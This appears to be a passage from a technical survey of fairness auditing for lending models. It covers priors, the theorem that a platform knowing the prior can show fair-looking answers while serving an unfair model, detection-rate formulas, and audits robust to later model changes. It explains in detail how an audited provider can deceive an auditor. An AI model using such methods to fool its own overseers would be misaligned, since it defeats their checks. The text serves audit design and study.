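The auditor can't confirm this assumption, because it concerns a model they can't see. If they base the prior on repayment records from ordinary banks, but the lender specialises in people who have just arrived in the country, the lender's honest decisions may look very strange by the banks' standards. The assumption can also fail by chance. If the auditor accepts error rates below 25% on 100 labelled cases, an honest lender whose model is wrong about 20% of all applicants will still fail about 13%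 of the time. A wider prior makes honest platforms less likely to fail, but it also lets more dishonest answers through. If the prior contains every possible model, every platform passes, whether or not it is honest.

The second assumption excludes cases in which the auditor already knows the result. If no plausible model is fair and the served model is plausible, the auditor can conclude, without sending any applications, that the served model is unfair. They might still want to know how large the gap is.

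The auditor also has no need to ask whether the served model is fair if *H* lies wholly inside *F*, because every plausible model is then fair. This could happen if every plausible model had a gap between 0.01 and 0.03 and the tolerance were 0.05. The two assumptions do not exclude this case, since *H* and *F* overlap in it. The audit has an open question to answer only if *H* contains at least one fair model and at least one unfair one.

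An auditor can sometimes check this in advance. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) developed a method for finding the range of group disparities among all models that predict about as well as a benchmark. They intended it for organisations that know how much accuracy they can give up but find it hard to name an acceptable disparity. If an auditor takes those models as *H*, the range shows where *H* lies relative to *F*. If the range is entirely inside or entirely outside the tolerance, the prior alone proves fairness or unfairness, respectively. An audit is useful when the range crosses the limit.

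The earlier example of twenty loan applicants shows how the two assumptions constrain the prior. Eight of the ten women and four of the ten men would repay. Suppose the auditor knows which applicants would repay and counts a model as plausible if it makes few enough mistakes about them. A model with no mistakes approves 80% of the women and 40% of the men, a gap of 0.4. Each changed decision moves one group's approval rate by 0.1, so any model with equal rates must make at least four mistakes.

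The lender in the example makes four mistakes. It refuses two women and one man who would repay, and approves one man who would not. If the auditor allows at most three mistakes, the prior excludes the lender's real model, so the first assumption is false and the auditor would call the lender's honest answers dishonest. The auditor would do the same to any lender that had honestly equalised its approval rates, because no model in this prior is fair. An auditor who finds that no plausible model is fair should therefore check whether the prior is too narrow before drawing conclusions about the lender.

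If the auditor allows four mistakes, both assumptions hold. The prior then contains 6,196 answer patterns, of which 1,001 are fair.

### Why a prior that the platform knows detects nothing

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the honesty test fails against any platform that knows the prior. The proof is short:

1. The platform knows *F*, because the auditor has announced the fairness criterion.
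2. The platform knows *H*, by supposition.
3. By the second assumption, at least one model belongs to both *H* and *F*.
4. If the platform shows the auditor such a model, it passes both tests, whatever model it serves to users.

The third step is the important one, and it depends on the same overlap between fair and plausible models that made the audit necessary. Without this overlap, the platform would have no model to show that was both fair and plausible, and the proof would fail. But the auditor would then not need an audit, because they would already know that the served model was unfair. So when the prior is public, an audit either can't catch a platform that exploits the overlap or adds nothing to what the auditor already knows. A larger audit set helps only if the extra cases remove the overlap and so settle by themselves whether the served model is fair.

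The theorem describes what a platform could hide by choosing its answers to fit the prior. An auditor can still use a public prior to catch a lender whose test server gives wrong answers by accident, because nobody chose those answers to look plausible.

Having no prior is an extreme case of the theorem. Every model is then plausible to the auditor, and the platform knows this. In their work on imperfect sources, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove directly that an auditor with one interface and nothing to compare it with cannot detect false answers that meet the fairness threshold.

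The auditor therefore has to keep either the fairness criterion or the prior secret. The criterion has to be public because lenders need to know the standard they have to meet, and Godinot notes that an opaque test would create regulatory uncertainty. The prior must therefore be secret. Auditors commonly use public datasets and public models to learn what good performance on a task looks like, but the theorem rules out relying on either.

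*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, in which Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements they turned up, without filtering scams systematically. Although this was not a fairness audit, and Meta learned the regulators' queries rather than a prior, the case shows that a platform can satisfy a known check without fixing the problem behind it. Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which queries count towards the audit, so that detection depends less on a secret prior.

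Keeping the prior secret also creates problems. A lender accused of dishonesty will want to see the evidence, but an auditor who discloses the prior can't rely on it to test that lender again. Outsiders also can't tell whether the auditor fixed the prior before the audit or adjusted it afterwards to get a particular result. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that existing defences, including priors, trusted sources, hidden audit sets and cryptographic proofs, all assume a trustworthy auditor. An auditor who leaks the prior to a favoured platform gives it what it needs to pass.

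### An example with four applicants

An example with two women and two men is small enough to list every answer pattern. Both women and the first man would repay a loan, but the second man would not. If 1 stands for repayment or approval and the women come first, the true labels are (1,1),(1,0).

The auditor considers a model plausible if its answers disagree with at most one label. Five of the sixteen possible patterns qualify:

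| Answers | Disagreements with the labels | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1),(1,0) | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | No |
| (0,1),(1,0) | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | Yes |
| (1,0),(1,0) | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | Yes |
| (1,1),(0,0) | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | No |
| (1,1),(1,1) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | Yes |

Three of the five plausible patterns are fair and two are not, so the prior leaves the question open and an audit is worthwhile. If the auditor allowed no disagreement, *H* would contain only the first pattern, and the auditor would know without querying the platform that it had a gap of 0.5. If the second woman would default, like the second man, the labels would be (1,0),(1,0). With no disagreement allowed, the only plausible pattern would then be fair, and the auditor would again have no need to query the platform.

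A platform that serves (1,1),(0,0) approves both women and refuses both men, so its gap is the largest possible. It disagrees with only one label, so it is in *H* and the first assumption holds. If it answers honestly, it passes the honesty test but fails the fairness test.

To appear fair, the platform has to show the auditor answers that differ from its served model's. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that a platform that doesn't know the prior stays as close as it can to its served model, since it has reason to think that model plausible. Six of the sixteen patterns are fair, but each differs from the served pattern in exactly two answers, so closeness doesn't favor any of them. The three fair patterns in the table would pass. The auditor would reject the other three, (1,0),(0,1), (0,1),(0,1) and (0,0),(0,0), as implausible because each disagrees with three of the four labels. A platform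 that picks at random among the six therefore gets caught half the time, while one that knows *H* can always pick a pattern that passes.

Keeping the prior secret doesn't help against every unfair platform. A platform that serves the true labels exactly has a gap of 0.5 and needs to change only one answer to appear fair. It can do this in three ways, all of which are in *H*, so it escapes detection even if it knows nothing about the prior. How often an auditor can expect to catch a dishonest platform therefore depends on where the served model lies within the prior, which matters for the detection rates of larger audits.

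*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) uses the same construction for any number of people. It represents each possible model as a list of changes to the predictions of the most accurate possible model, and keeps the lists that stay within an error limit. Some of the resulting patterns might never come from an ordinary training method. An auditor who counts them as plausible gives a dishonest platform more ways to avoid detection than necessary. For example, if the two women submitted identical forms, no fixed rule that looks only at the form could approve one and refuse the other. The auditor could then rule out two of the three fair patterns in the table, leaving three plausible patterns instead of five.

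### Where a prior can come from

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the prior broadly enough to cover several earlier kinds of audit. These audits differ in where the prior information comes from, and therefore in how much of it the platform already knows.

| Basis of the prior | Models in *H* | Usual source of the information | When an honest platform falls outside *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | All models of a stated type | The platform | It uses some other type of model |
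| Labelled data | All models with few enough errors on the auditor's cases | The auditor | The labels don't suit its users, or the error limit is too strict |
| Explanations | All models that fit the explanations | The platform | The explanations simplify its model too much |
| Second interface | All models that agree with decisions users received | Users, or an auditor acting as one | It has changed its model, or the records don't match the audit queries |

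Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows only which family the lender's model belongs to, such as linear classifiers, which add up weighted entries from the form and compare the total with a cut-off. If the family is narrow, some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, if a lender states that it approves everyone above a certain income and no one else, but it approves applicants at $30,000 and $50,000 and refuses one at $40,000, no model in the stated family could have produced those answers. The auditor can't rule out any answers this way if the family is flexible enough to reproduce every possible list of them.

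The lender itself usually declares the family, so it knows the prior, and the theorem applies. Yan and Zhang instead used the family to limit what the lender could change after the audit.

**Labelled data.** Garcia Bourrée and colleagues themselves build the prior from cases for which the auditor knows the right answer. If *D* is the auditor's set of labelled cases, *L*(*h*, *D*) is the share of them that the model *h* gets wrong, and τ is a limit that the auditor sets, the prior is

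*H* = { *h* : *L*(*h*, *D*) < τ }

The auditor checks whether the platform's answers are accurate enough to be believable. In content moderation, the test cases might include posts that any reasonable filter should let through. Such cases are harder to find in lending.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) is a forerunner of this idea. To audit a model that scored loan risk, Tan and colleagues trained two simpler models that people could read, one to imitate the risk scores and the other to predict which borrowers defaulted. Both were the same type of model and used the same data and features, so a difference between them probably reflected a difference between the scores and the real outcomes. This inference was stronger when the imitation was more faithful and the outcome model more accurate. Tan and colleagues wanted to know how the scoring model used each feature,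 and did not assume that the platform was giving false answers. An auditor who does assume this has to keep the outcome data private.

Keeping the file private may not be enough, because the platform has trained its own model on similar data and can guess many of the auditor's labels. A labelled prior is therefore best treated as partly secret. It also carries over any unfairness in the labels, since a platform that departs from them to treat people more equally will look less plausible.

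A platform can give the auditor reasons along with its decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows how much these explanations can narrow down the models the platform might be using. With some kinds of explanation, such as the path an application takes through a decision tree, the auditor can continue until only one model fits. Another kind describes how an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. When an auditor using this kind clears a linear model, the only models that still fit give the feature in question no weight. These results are valuable if the explanations are true, but the platform writes them and could misstate its reasons.

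*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) studies false explanations. In the paper's setting, customers give the auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the company has to explain those decisions with a simple model that imitates its own. The auditor compares the simple model's imitation errors in the two groups and suspects the company if they differ by more than a threshold.

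Even an honest simplification makes the company look fairer than it is. Suppose the company's own gap is 0.20, and in both groups the simple model reproduces 90% of the approvals but turns 10% of the refusals into approvals. The simple model's gap is then 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. Shamsabadi and colleagues call this kind of understatement irreducible. Because it affects honest companies too, it is a different problem from the one in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theorem about known priors, although they equate the two. The auditor has to set the threshold loosely enough to allow for this understatement.

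The choice of threshold also decides whether *H* and *F* overlap. In one experiment with records of criminal defendants, the company's model had a gap of 0.214. At a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew the test could have presented a simple model with no gap. At 0.1, the fairest simple model that passed had a gap of 0.107. The tighter threshold removed the overlap with exact parity, but a company could still have halved the gap it reported, and an auditor with a tolerance of 0.11 would have accepted it. In this setting, the auditor already had the customers' real decisions and could have computed the gap among those customers without any explanation.

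**Second interface.** Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe a prior based on the served model's own answers as ideal but generally out of reach. Auditors can approximate it by collecting decisions through the interface that users see. *H* then contains the models that agree with those decisions. This checks honesty more directly than labelled data does, because an honest platform's answers to the auditor may differ from many of the correct labels but should match the decisions its users see, except where the platform has updated its model or the auditor has mismatched records.

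The theorem still applies. If the lender knows which forty applicants have given the auditor their decision letters, it can answer truthfully for those forty applications and adjust its answers for the rest. Having a letter for every application in the audit set would prevent this, but the auditor could then compute the gap from the letters without the lender's answers.

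## Using private labelled cases to detect dishonest answers

If a lender alters some of its answers to an audit to close a fairness gap, it will usually add mistakes to the ones its model already makes. An auditor who knows the right answers can count these mistakes. The labelled-data prior of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues is based on this idea.

The platform sees the forms but not the labels. It fails the honesty test if its share of wrong answers exceeds the auditor's limit. How often the test catches a dishonest platform depends on the limit, the labels and which models platforms really use.

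### A ball around the labels

In the earlier example, eight women and four men among the twenty applicants would repay. A lender's answers are a list of twenty ones and zeros, which is a point in twenty-dimensional space. The distance between two lists is the square root of the number of answers on which they differ. The correct labels are also a point, and the prior *H* is a ball around it with radius τ. If the limit is four mistakes, τ = √4 = 2.

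The fair set is a flat surface in the same space, because equal approval rates amount to a single linear equation in the answers. Call it the fair plane, and let δ be its distance from the labels. (This δ is a distance, not the tolerance on the gap from earlier.) If the two groups are the same size, the labels have a gap of *g*, and the auditor allows a share *r* of *n* answers to be wrong, then

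δ = |*g*|√*n* / 2

τ = √(*rn*)

δ/τ = |*g*| / (2√*r*)

In the example, *g* is 0.4 and *r* is 4/20, so δ is 0.89, τ is 2 and the ratio is 0.45. The ratio doesn't depend on *n*. It rises when the labels are more unequal or the auditor allows fewer mistakes.

As in the example with four applicants, a dishonest platform that doesn't know the prior sends the fair answers nearest to its own. In the picture, this moves its point straight to the fair plane, and the auditor catches the platform if the point lands outside the ball.

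### The detection rate

The ball and the plane meet in a disc of radius √(τ² − δ²). Consider the cylinder that has this disc as its cross-section and runs at right angles to the plane. A platform escapes detection if its served model lies inside the cylinder, and is caught if the model lies elsewhere in the ball. If the served model is equally likely to be at any point in the ball, the detection rate is the fraction of the ball's volume outside the cylinder.

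With three queries, the space has three dimensions and the calculation is short:

1. Removing the cylinder from the ball leaves a ring that extends a distance δ on either side of the centre.
2. At height *z*, the ring's cross-section is a disc of area π(τ² − *z*²) with a hole of area π(τ² − δ²), which leaves π(δ² − *z*²).
3. Adding up these areas from *z* = −δ to *z* = δ gives a volume of (4/3)πδ³.
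4. The whole ball has a volume of (4/3)πτ³, so the detection rate is (δ/τ)³.

If the fair plane is half a radius from the labels, the auditor catches one dishonest platform in eight. For *n* queries, the same argument gives

*P* = 1 − (1/*W*ₙ) [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((*n*−1)/2) ]

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and *W*ₙ is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The two terms in the square brackets are the parts of the ball where a platform escapes: the rounded caps at the ends of the cylinder and the straight section between them.

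Garcia Bourrée and colleagues print their theorem with a minus sign between those two terms, as does Godinot's 2026 thesis draft, but the volumes in their proof require a plus. With a minus, three queries at a ratio of one half would give a probability of 1.25. Their lower bound on the detection rate is also wrong. For four queries at the same ratio, it gives 0.55, but the true rate is 0.20. Godinot infers from the bound that the labels in a large audit set should be close to parity. The corrected formula doesn't support that advice, because the detection rate rises with δ/τ for any number of queries.

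| Queries | δ/τ = 0.1 | δ/τ = 0.2 | δ/τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.75 | over 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

When δ = 0, the labels have no gap and the detection rate is zero, because the fair plane passes through the centre of the ball and moving straight to it never takes a platform further from the labels. The detection rate would also be zero if the auditor tested equal opportunity instead of parity. A model that matched every label would approve everyone who would repay, in both groups, so the labels always satisfy equal opportunity and δ is always zero.

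When δ = τ, the plane touches the ball at a single point and the detection rate is one. This rate is of limited use because hardly any plausible model is fair in that case, or none if the limit excludes the edge of the ball. The auditor could therefore have concluded, almost without an audit, that the served model was unfair. An auditor can always lower τ until it equals δ, but each reduction makes it more likely that an honest platform's model falls outside the ball.

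Between these limits, more queries help a great deal in theory. An auditor whose labels have a gap of 0.2 and who allows 20% of answers to be wrong has a ratio of 0.22. Judging by the table, a thousand queries would then catch nearly every dishonest platform. This estimate assumes that all models in the ball are equally likely.

### Are all plausible models equally likely?

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat all plausible models as equally likely because the auditor can't see how the platform trains its models and so has no basis for favouring one over another. But the auditor does know that platforms try to choose accurate models, and the assumption leaves this out.

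The example of twenty applicants is small enough to check by counting. With at most four mistakes allowed, 5,195 of the plausible answer patterns are unfair. Suppose each is equally likely to be the served model, and the lender picks at random among the fair patterns nearest to its own. The auditor then catches it 79% of the time. The formula gives 77%, even though it treats answers as continuous quantities and a real lender can only say yes or no. The average hides large differences between lenders:

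| Mistakes in the served model | Unfair patterns | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 190 | 38% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 55% |
| 4 | 3,844 | 88% |

The test mostly catches lenders whose models were already barely plausible. These lenders dominate the average because there are far more ways to make four mistakes than one. An accurate lender can change several answers before it reaches the limit, so the auditor rarely catches it.

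The imbalance gets much worse as the audit grows. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 200 mistakes, fewer than one in a million plausible patterns contain 190 mistakes or fewer. If all plausible patterns are equally likely, the auditor would have to treat a lender with a 19% error rate as extremely improbable, even though it could easily be an ordinary lender with a slightly better model. The high detection rates for large audits come from assuming that almost every platform makes close to the maximum number of mistakes allowed.

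Most of the patterns in the ball also consist of scattered mistakes that no ordinary training method would produce. Real models tend to make similar mistakes about similar people. An auditor could get a more realistic detection rate by training many models on the task, working out the nearest fair answers for each, and counting how many exceed the limit. The formula still shows what makes detection easier, but a regulator could not quote its output as the probability of detection for an actual lender.

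### What simulated audits found

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested the method on trained models. For ACSEmployment, a task that uses US census data to predict whether a person has a job, they used data from Minnesota in 2018 and compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else. They trained two common types of model, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they trained a small neural network to recognise whether a person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and compared men with women.

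For each served model, they produced fair-looking answers by adapting four standard methods for repairing unfair models. They then measured the concealable unfairness, the difference between the gap in the honest answers and the gap in the altered ones.

With no limit on errors, the altered answers hid gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, enough to hide the model's whole gap in almost every case. Honest models had error rates of roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the data and the type of model, so no single error limit would have suited all of them.

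The researchers next set the limit for each task at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained on it, and varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. For "smiling", the largest gap that stayed under the limit fell to zero as the number of cases grew. For "high cheekbones" and for both census models, some unfairness remained hidden even with 5,000 cases.

These results are hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts almost certain detection at 5,000 queries unless the labels are very nearly fair. The researchers tried only four ways of altering answers, so a platform might hide more than they measured.

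Godinot attributes the difference between tasks to noise in the labels. People mostly agree on whether someone in a photograph is smiling, but whether cheekbones are "high" can depend on who is judging. When the labels are noisy, even the best model makes many mistakes, so the auditor has to allow a high error rate. Altering answers also reduces accuracy less, because if a label is close to a coin toss, a changed answer is about as likely to match it as the original was. On their conference poster, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe this as hiding in the noise.

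The explanation is plausible, but two photograph tasks and one census task can't establish it. A more direct test would add known amounts of noise to the "smiling" labels and see whether the hideable gap returned. If noise is the cause, the method is poorly suited to lending, because whether someone repays depends on later events, such as illness or losing a job, that don't appear on the application form. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, similarly describe private priors as a defence that works only under certain conditions.

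### Repair or pretence

The most serious objection to the method is that an auditor may mistake a real fairness repair for deception. To repair an unfair model, a platform looks for a model that treats the groups equally and otherwise departs as little as possible from the original. To deceive an auditor, it looks for answers that meet the same two conditions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write in their poster that "any good fairness repair is a good audit manipulation." They note that the two are the same mathematical problem, except that the deception has to work only on the audit set.

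Suppose one lender approves 60% of women and 40% of men but sends the auditor fair answers instead of its real decisions. Another lender starts with the same model, finds the same fair answers, and uses them for all its applicants. The auditor sees only the answers, which are identical, so the honesty test gives both lenders the same result although only the first is dishonest.

In the example of the twenty applicants, the lender makes four mistakes and has a gap of 0.2. Of the 66 fair patterns nearest to its own, 55 contain more than four mistakes. The auditor therefore catches the lender 83% of the time if it pretends to be fair by sending one of the 66 at random, but wrongly accuses it just as often if it really adopts one of them. More generally, when repair and pretence both lead to the nearest fair answers, the auditor catches pretenders at the same rate as it wrongly accuses lenders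 that repaired the same models.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues state that their test has no false positives, but this follows from their assumption that the served model is always plausible. Repairing a model can make that assumption false. A platform that has repaired its model has no motive to give false answers, but the test would still flag it if its answers contained too many mistakes.

The test can't show whether a lender has made its model fairer or is only pretending to. It measures how far the lender's answers are from the labels, and they may differ for reasons other than pretence. An auditor who finds fair but inaccurate answers has grounds to ask the lender when it changed its model and to check what decisions recent applicants received, but needs that evidence before calling the lender dishonest.

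### Labels that carry earlier discrimination

The objection is stronger when the labels are unfair. The test gets its power from δ, which is large when the labels have a large gap. If the gap reflects real differences in repayment, a lender that equalises its approval rates gives up some accuracy. But the gap could also reflect how earlier lenders treated people.

Suppose the auditor can't get repayment records and uses loan officers' past decisions as labels instead. The officers approved eight of the ten women and four of the ten men, and three of the men they refused would have repaid. If a lender's model correctly approves those three men, the honesty test counts three mistakes. With a limit of four, the model can make only one more. A lender that copied the officers' decisions exactly would have none, so the test would favour the lender that continued the officers' discrimination.

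Repayment records avoid this problem, but they exist only for people who got a loan from some lender. If earlier lenders approved men only when their finances were exceptionally strong, the men with records will be more likely to repay than men who apply today, and an auditor who relies on these records will misjudge how accurate an honest model should be.

An auditor can also increase δ by choosing which cases to send. For example, a set of mostly women who repaid and men who defaulted has a very large label gap, which makes altered answers easier to spot. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that choosing cases this way can bias estimates of fairness and accuracy. The auditor could learn little about ordinary applicants from the approval rates in such a set, and an honest lender that approves men and women at equal rates overall would still show a large gap in approval rates on it.

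### Setting the limit and the cost of a false accusation

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest two ways to set τ. The auditor can take the error rate of the best available models as a minimum, or train a range of models on the task and measure their accuracy. They use the best model's error rate in their experiments and leave further calibration to future work.

The best model's error rate is too strict a limit for real audits. A lender with a slightly worse model would usually fail, although using a mediocre model is not dishonest. Even a lender with a model as good as the best one would fail about half the time, because its error rate on the auditor's cases varies by chance.

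An auditor who knows how accurate an honest lender's model would be can easily allow for chance. Suppose an honest model gets 20% of all applicants wrong and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation. The limit on the error rate in the audit then has to be about 26.6% with 100 cases, 22.1% with 1,000 and 20.9% with 5,000. A larger audit set lets the auditor use a tighter limit without accusing more honest lenders.

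Any margin above the lender's own error rate lets the lender hide a gap. If the two groups are the same size, changing 1% of all answers can close two points of the gap. Even if every change adds a mistake, the margins given above would on average let the lender hide gaps of about 13, 4 and 2 points. The lender could hide larger gaps if some changes happened to match the labels.

Sending more cases doesn't reduce the auditor's uncertainty about which models honest lenders use. If honest error rates range from 20% to 25%, the limit has to be at least 25%. A lender with an error rate of 20% then has a margin of five points, which is enough to hide a gap of ten. The auditor could narrow the range by learning more about the lender's business, for example whether it serves people with no credit history.

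An overall error limit can miss changed answers that affect a small group. If men are a tenth of the cases, changing the answers for 1% of all cases can shift the men's approval rate by ten percentage points while barely affecting the overall error rate. The auditor can instead set a separate limit for each group, but the men's error rate will vary more by chance, so their limit will need a wider margin.

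The auditor should include repaired models when estimating the expected accuracy, to avoid accusing lenders that have repaired theirs. This usually raises the limit, and it lets through pretenders whose answers look like those of a repaired model. Tuning τ can't remove that trade-off, because the two kinds of lender may send identical answers.

How strict the test should be also depends on how common dishonesty is. Suppose a regulator audits 100 lenders, of which 10 are dishonest, and the test catches half of the dishonest ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The regulator would flag five dishonest lenders and, on average, 4.5 honest ones, so almost half the accusations would be false.

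A falsely accused lender can lose customers and face legal fees. False accusations can also harm borrowers, because if lenders learn that equalising their approval rates makes them look dishonest, they have a reason to leave an unfair model as it is. A regulator could reduce these harms by using the error limit only to decide which lenders to investigate, and by penalising a lender for dishonesty only if its answers to the auditor differ from the decisions its applicants received.

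## What a passed audit guarantees if the model can change

The lender could answer every query truthfully, pass the audit and replace its model a month later, perhaps for an innocent reason such as new repayment data or a change in the market. Even if the new model gives the same answer to every audit query, the audit may no longer describe the decisions that applicants get.

### The models that still fit the answers

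Let *H* be the family of models that the lender might use, *h*\* the model it served during the audit, and *S* the audit set. The models that remain possible afterwards are

*V* = { *h* ∈ *H* : *h*(*x*) = *h*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* }

and the range of fairness gaps among them is

*R* = max μ(*h*) − min μ(*h*), both taken over *V*.

Yan and Zhang introduced this way of judging an audit. They call an audit manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate lies within ε of the gap of every model in *V*. The midpoint of the range of these gaps has the smallest worst-case error, so an estimate can meet this condition exactly when *R* ≤ 2ε.

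A random sample can estimate the gap well and still leave *R* large. To adapt their example, suppose a lender has 5,000 female applicants and refuses every man under any model it might use. The auditor queries 2,500 of the women at random and finds that the lender approves half of them. The estimated gap is 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of 0.014. But if the lender's model family is flexible enough, a new model could approve anywhere from none to all of the other 2,500 women, so the gap could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

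The contrast grows with the number of female applicants. If there are a million, an auditor can estimate the gap to within 0.25 with 90% confidence from 24 random queries. To guarantee the same precision even if the model later changes, the auditor would have to query half a million of the women.

### Choosing queries to narrow the range

An auditor who knows the family can choose queries that rule out as many of the troublesome models as possible. Yan and Zhang's optimal rule gives each set of remaining models a cost, which is the number of further queries the auditor needs in the worst case:

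Cost(*V*) = 0 if *R* ≤ 2ε

Cost(*V*) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(*V* with *h*(*x*) = *y*) otherwise

The audit then runs as follows:

1. Start with every model in the family.
2. If the remaining models' gaps span at most 2ε, stop and report the midpoint.
3. Otherwise, work out for each possible application how many more queries the auditor would need after the less helpful of the two answers, and send the application with the lowest number.
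4. Remove every model that disagrees with the lender's answer, and return to step 2.

Suppose the lender has 500 female and 500 male applicants, all with different incomes, and approves everyone above some income cut-off. There are 1,001 cut-offs that lead to different decisions. Each time the auditor queries the applicant in the middle of the remaining cut-offs, the answer rules out about half of them. After six queries, at most 16 cut-offs remain, with 15 undecided applicants between them, so the remaining gaps differ by at most 15/500, or 0.03. An estimate in the middle of that range is off by at most 0.015, which meets a target of ε = 0.02. The auditor doesn't need to find the exact cut-off, which would take about ten queries.

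No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case than this rule, but an auditor can hardly ever compute it, because step 3 requires looking ahead through every possible sequence of queries and answers. Yan and Zhang prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of models and applications can even approximate that worst-case number of queries to within a factor of 0.3 ln |*H*|.

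The practical algorithm instead starts from a guess at the lender's model. It looks for a short list of applications that would be enough to estimate the gap if the guess were right. To build the list, it finds the models with the largest and smallest gaps among those that agree with the guess on the list so far, then adds applications on which at least one of the two disagrees with the guess. It repeats this until the two gaps are within 2ε of each other, then sends the list to the lender. The audit ends if the lender's answers all match the guess. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the mistakes to improve the guess and builds a new list. The number of queries exceeds the optimal number by a factor that grows with the logarithms of the numbers of models and applications.

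Yan and Zhang tested this algorithm with logistic regression, a linear model, on records of criminal defendants and students. With budgets of 20 to 120 queries, it always left a smaller range than random sampling or a standard active-learning method did. It didn't always estimate the current gap most accurately, so an auditor who cares only about the current model has less reason to use it.

### When the model family can fit any answers

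The income cut-off was easy to audit because each answer settled many other decisions. If the lender's family can produce any combination of decisions, an answer about one applicant implies nothing about the next. Godinot and colleagues prove that the range is then

*R* = 2 − (β₁ + β₀)

where β₁ and β₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. To see why, let p̂₁ and p̂₀ be the approval rates among the queried women and men. The gap is largest if the lender approves every woman outside the audit set and refuses every man outside it:

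largest gap = β₁p̂₁ + (1 − β₁) − β₀p̂₀

smallest gap = β₁p̂₁ − β₀p̂₀ − (1 − β₀)

Subtracting the smallest gap from the largest cancels the approval rates and leaves the formula. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the range is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2 (from a gap of −1 to a gap of 1).

| Share of each group queried | Range | Possible later gaps if the queried cases show no gap |
|---|---|---|
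| 10% | 1.8 | −0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.6 | −0.80 to 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

It makes no difference which women or which men the auditor picks, so no method can beat a random draw that takes as many women and as many men as the method does. The split between groups does matter. If a lender has 900 female and 100 male applicants, an auditor with 100 queries can query 10% of each group, which leaves a range of 1.8, or query all the men, which leaves a range of 1 but reveals nothing about how the lender treats women.

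The shares refer to the people whose decisions the audit is supposed to cover. Next month's applicants are not in the audit set, so for them both shares are zero unless their forms match forms that the auditor sent. An auditor who doesn't know the lender's model family has to allow for every possible model, just as if the family could fit anything.

The theorem assumes that the lender can treat every applicant individually. A real model has to give identical forms the same decision, so it can favour women only as far as the form reveals the applicant's sex. If the groups are equally large and the best guess at sex from the form is wrong 30% of the time, no model that uses only the form can have a gap above 0.4.

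Godinot and colleagues also analyse a family with limited flexibility, whose models refuse everyone except up to *m* memorised people. Suppose there are 500 women and 500 men, *m* is 50, and the auditor has found no approvals. At the extremes, the lender could approve 50 women and no men, or 50 men and no women, so the range is 0.2 even if the auditor has sent hardly any queries. If *m* is 400 and the auditor has queried 100 people from each group without finding an approval, the range is 1.6, the same as for a fully flexible family.

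### A corollary that needs repair

A model that can fit any answers at all is an extreme case, so Godinot and colleagues add a corollary about more realistic ones. It covers families that can match any answers on the audit set and still predict the protected attribute elsewhere with a small error rate *e*. As printed, the corollary gives a lower limit on the range of

P(*S* | *A* = 1) + P(*S* | *A* = 0) − 2P(*S*) − 2*e*(1 − P(*S*))

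where each P is the share of people in the audit set. If the auditor queries the same share β of both groups, the first three terms cancel, which leaves −2*e*(1 − β). That is zero or negative. A range can never be negative, so the corollary rules nothing out in the most ordinary kind of audit. Godinot reprints it unchanged in his thesis.

The proof loses too much when it replaces a sum over the two groups with a weighted average. Keeping the sum gives a useful result. For two groups of equal size and equal audited shares, a model that predicts the group with error *e* has a gap of 1 − 2*e* among the people outside the audit set, and its opposite has the same gap with the sign reversed. The range is therefore at least

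2(1 − β)(1 − 2*e*)

With a tenth of each group audited and an error of 5%, this lower limit is 1.62. The theorem caps the range at 1.8 for any family, so the best choice of queries could improve on a random draw by at most 0.18. Godinot and colleagues' conclusion about very flexible models therefore roughly holds, as long as the protected attribute can be reliably inferred from the form. With an error of 30%, the lower limit drops to 0.72, and well-chosen queries might help much more.

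### What a fixed budget leaves open

Verma and colleagues ask how much an unfair lender could always gain after an audit of *B* cases, however well the auditor chose them. They assume a lender that can produce any combination of decisions. To widen the gap, it would approve people it now refuses in the favoured group and refuse people it now approves in the other. If *N* is the number of such people and *s* is the size of the larger group, the lender can widen the gap by at least

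(*N* − *B*) / *s*

If two groups of 500 each have an approval rate of one half, the lender can reverse 250 refusals in one group and 250 approvals in the other, so *N* is 500. After an audit of 200 cases, the lender can still create a gap of at least (500 − 200)/500, or 0.6.

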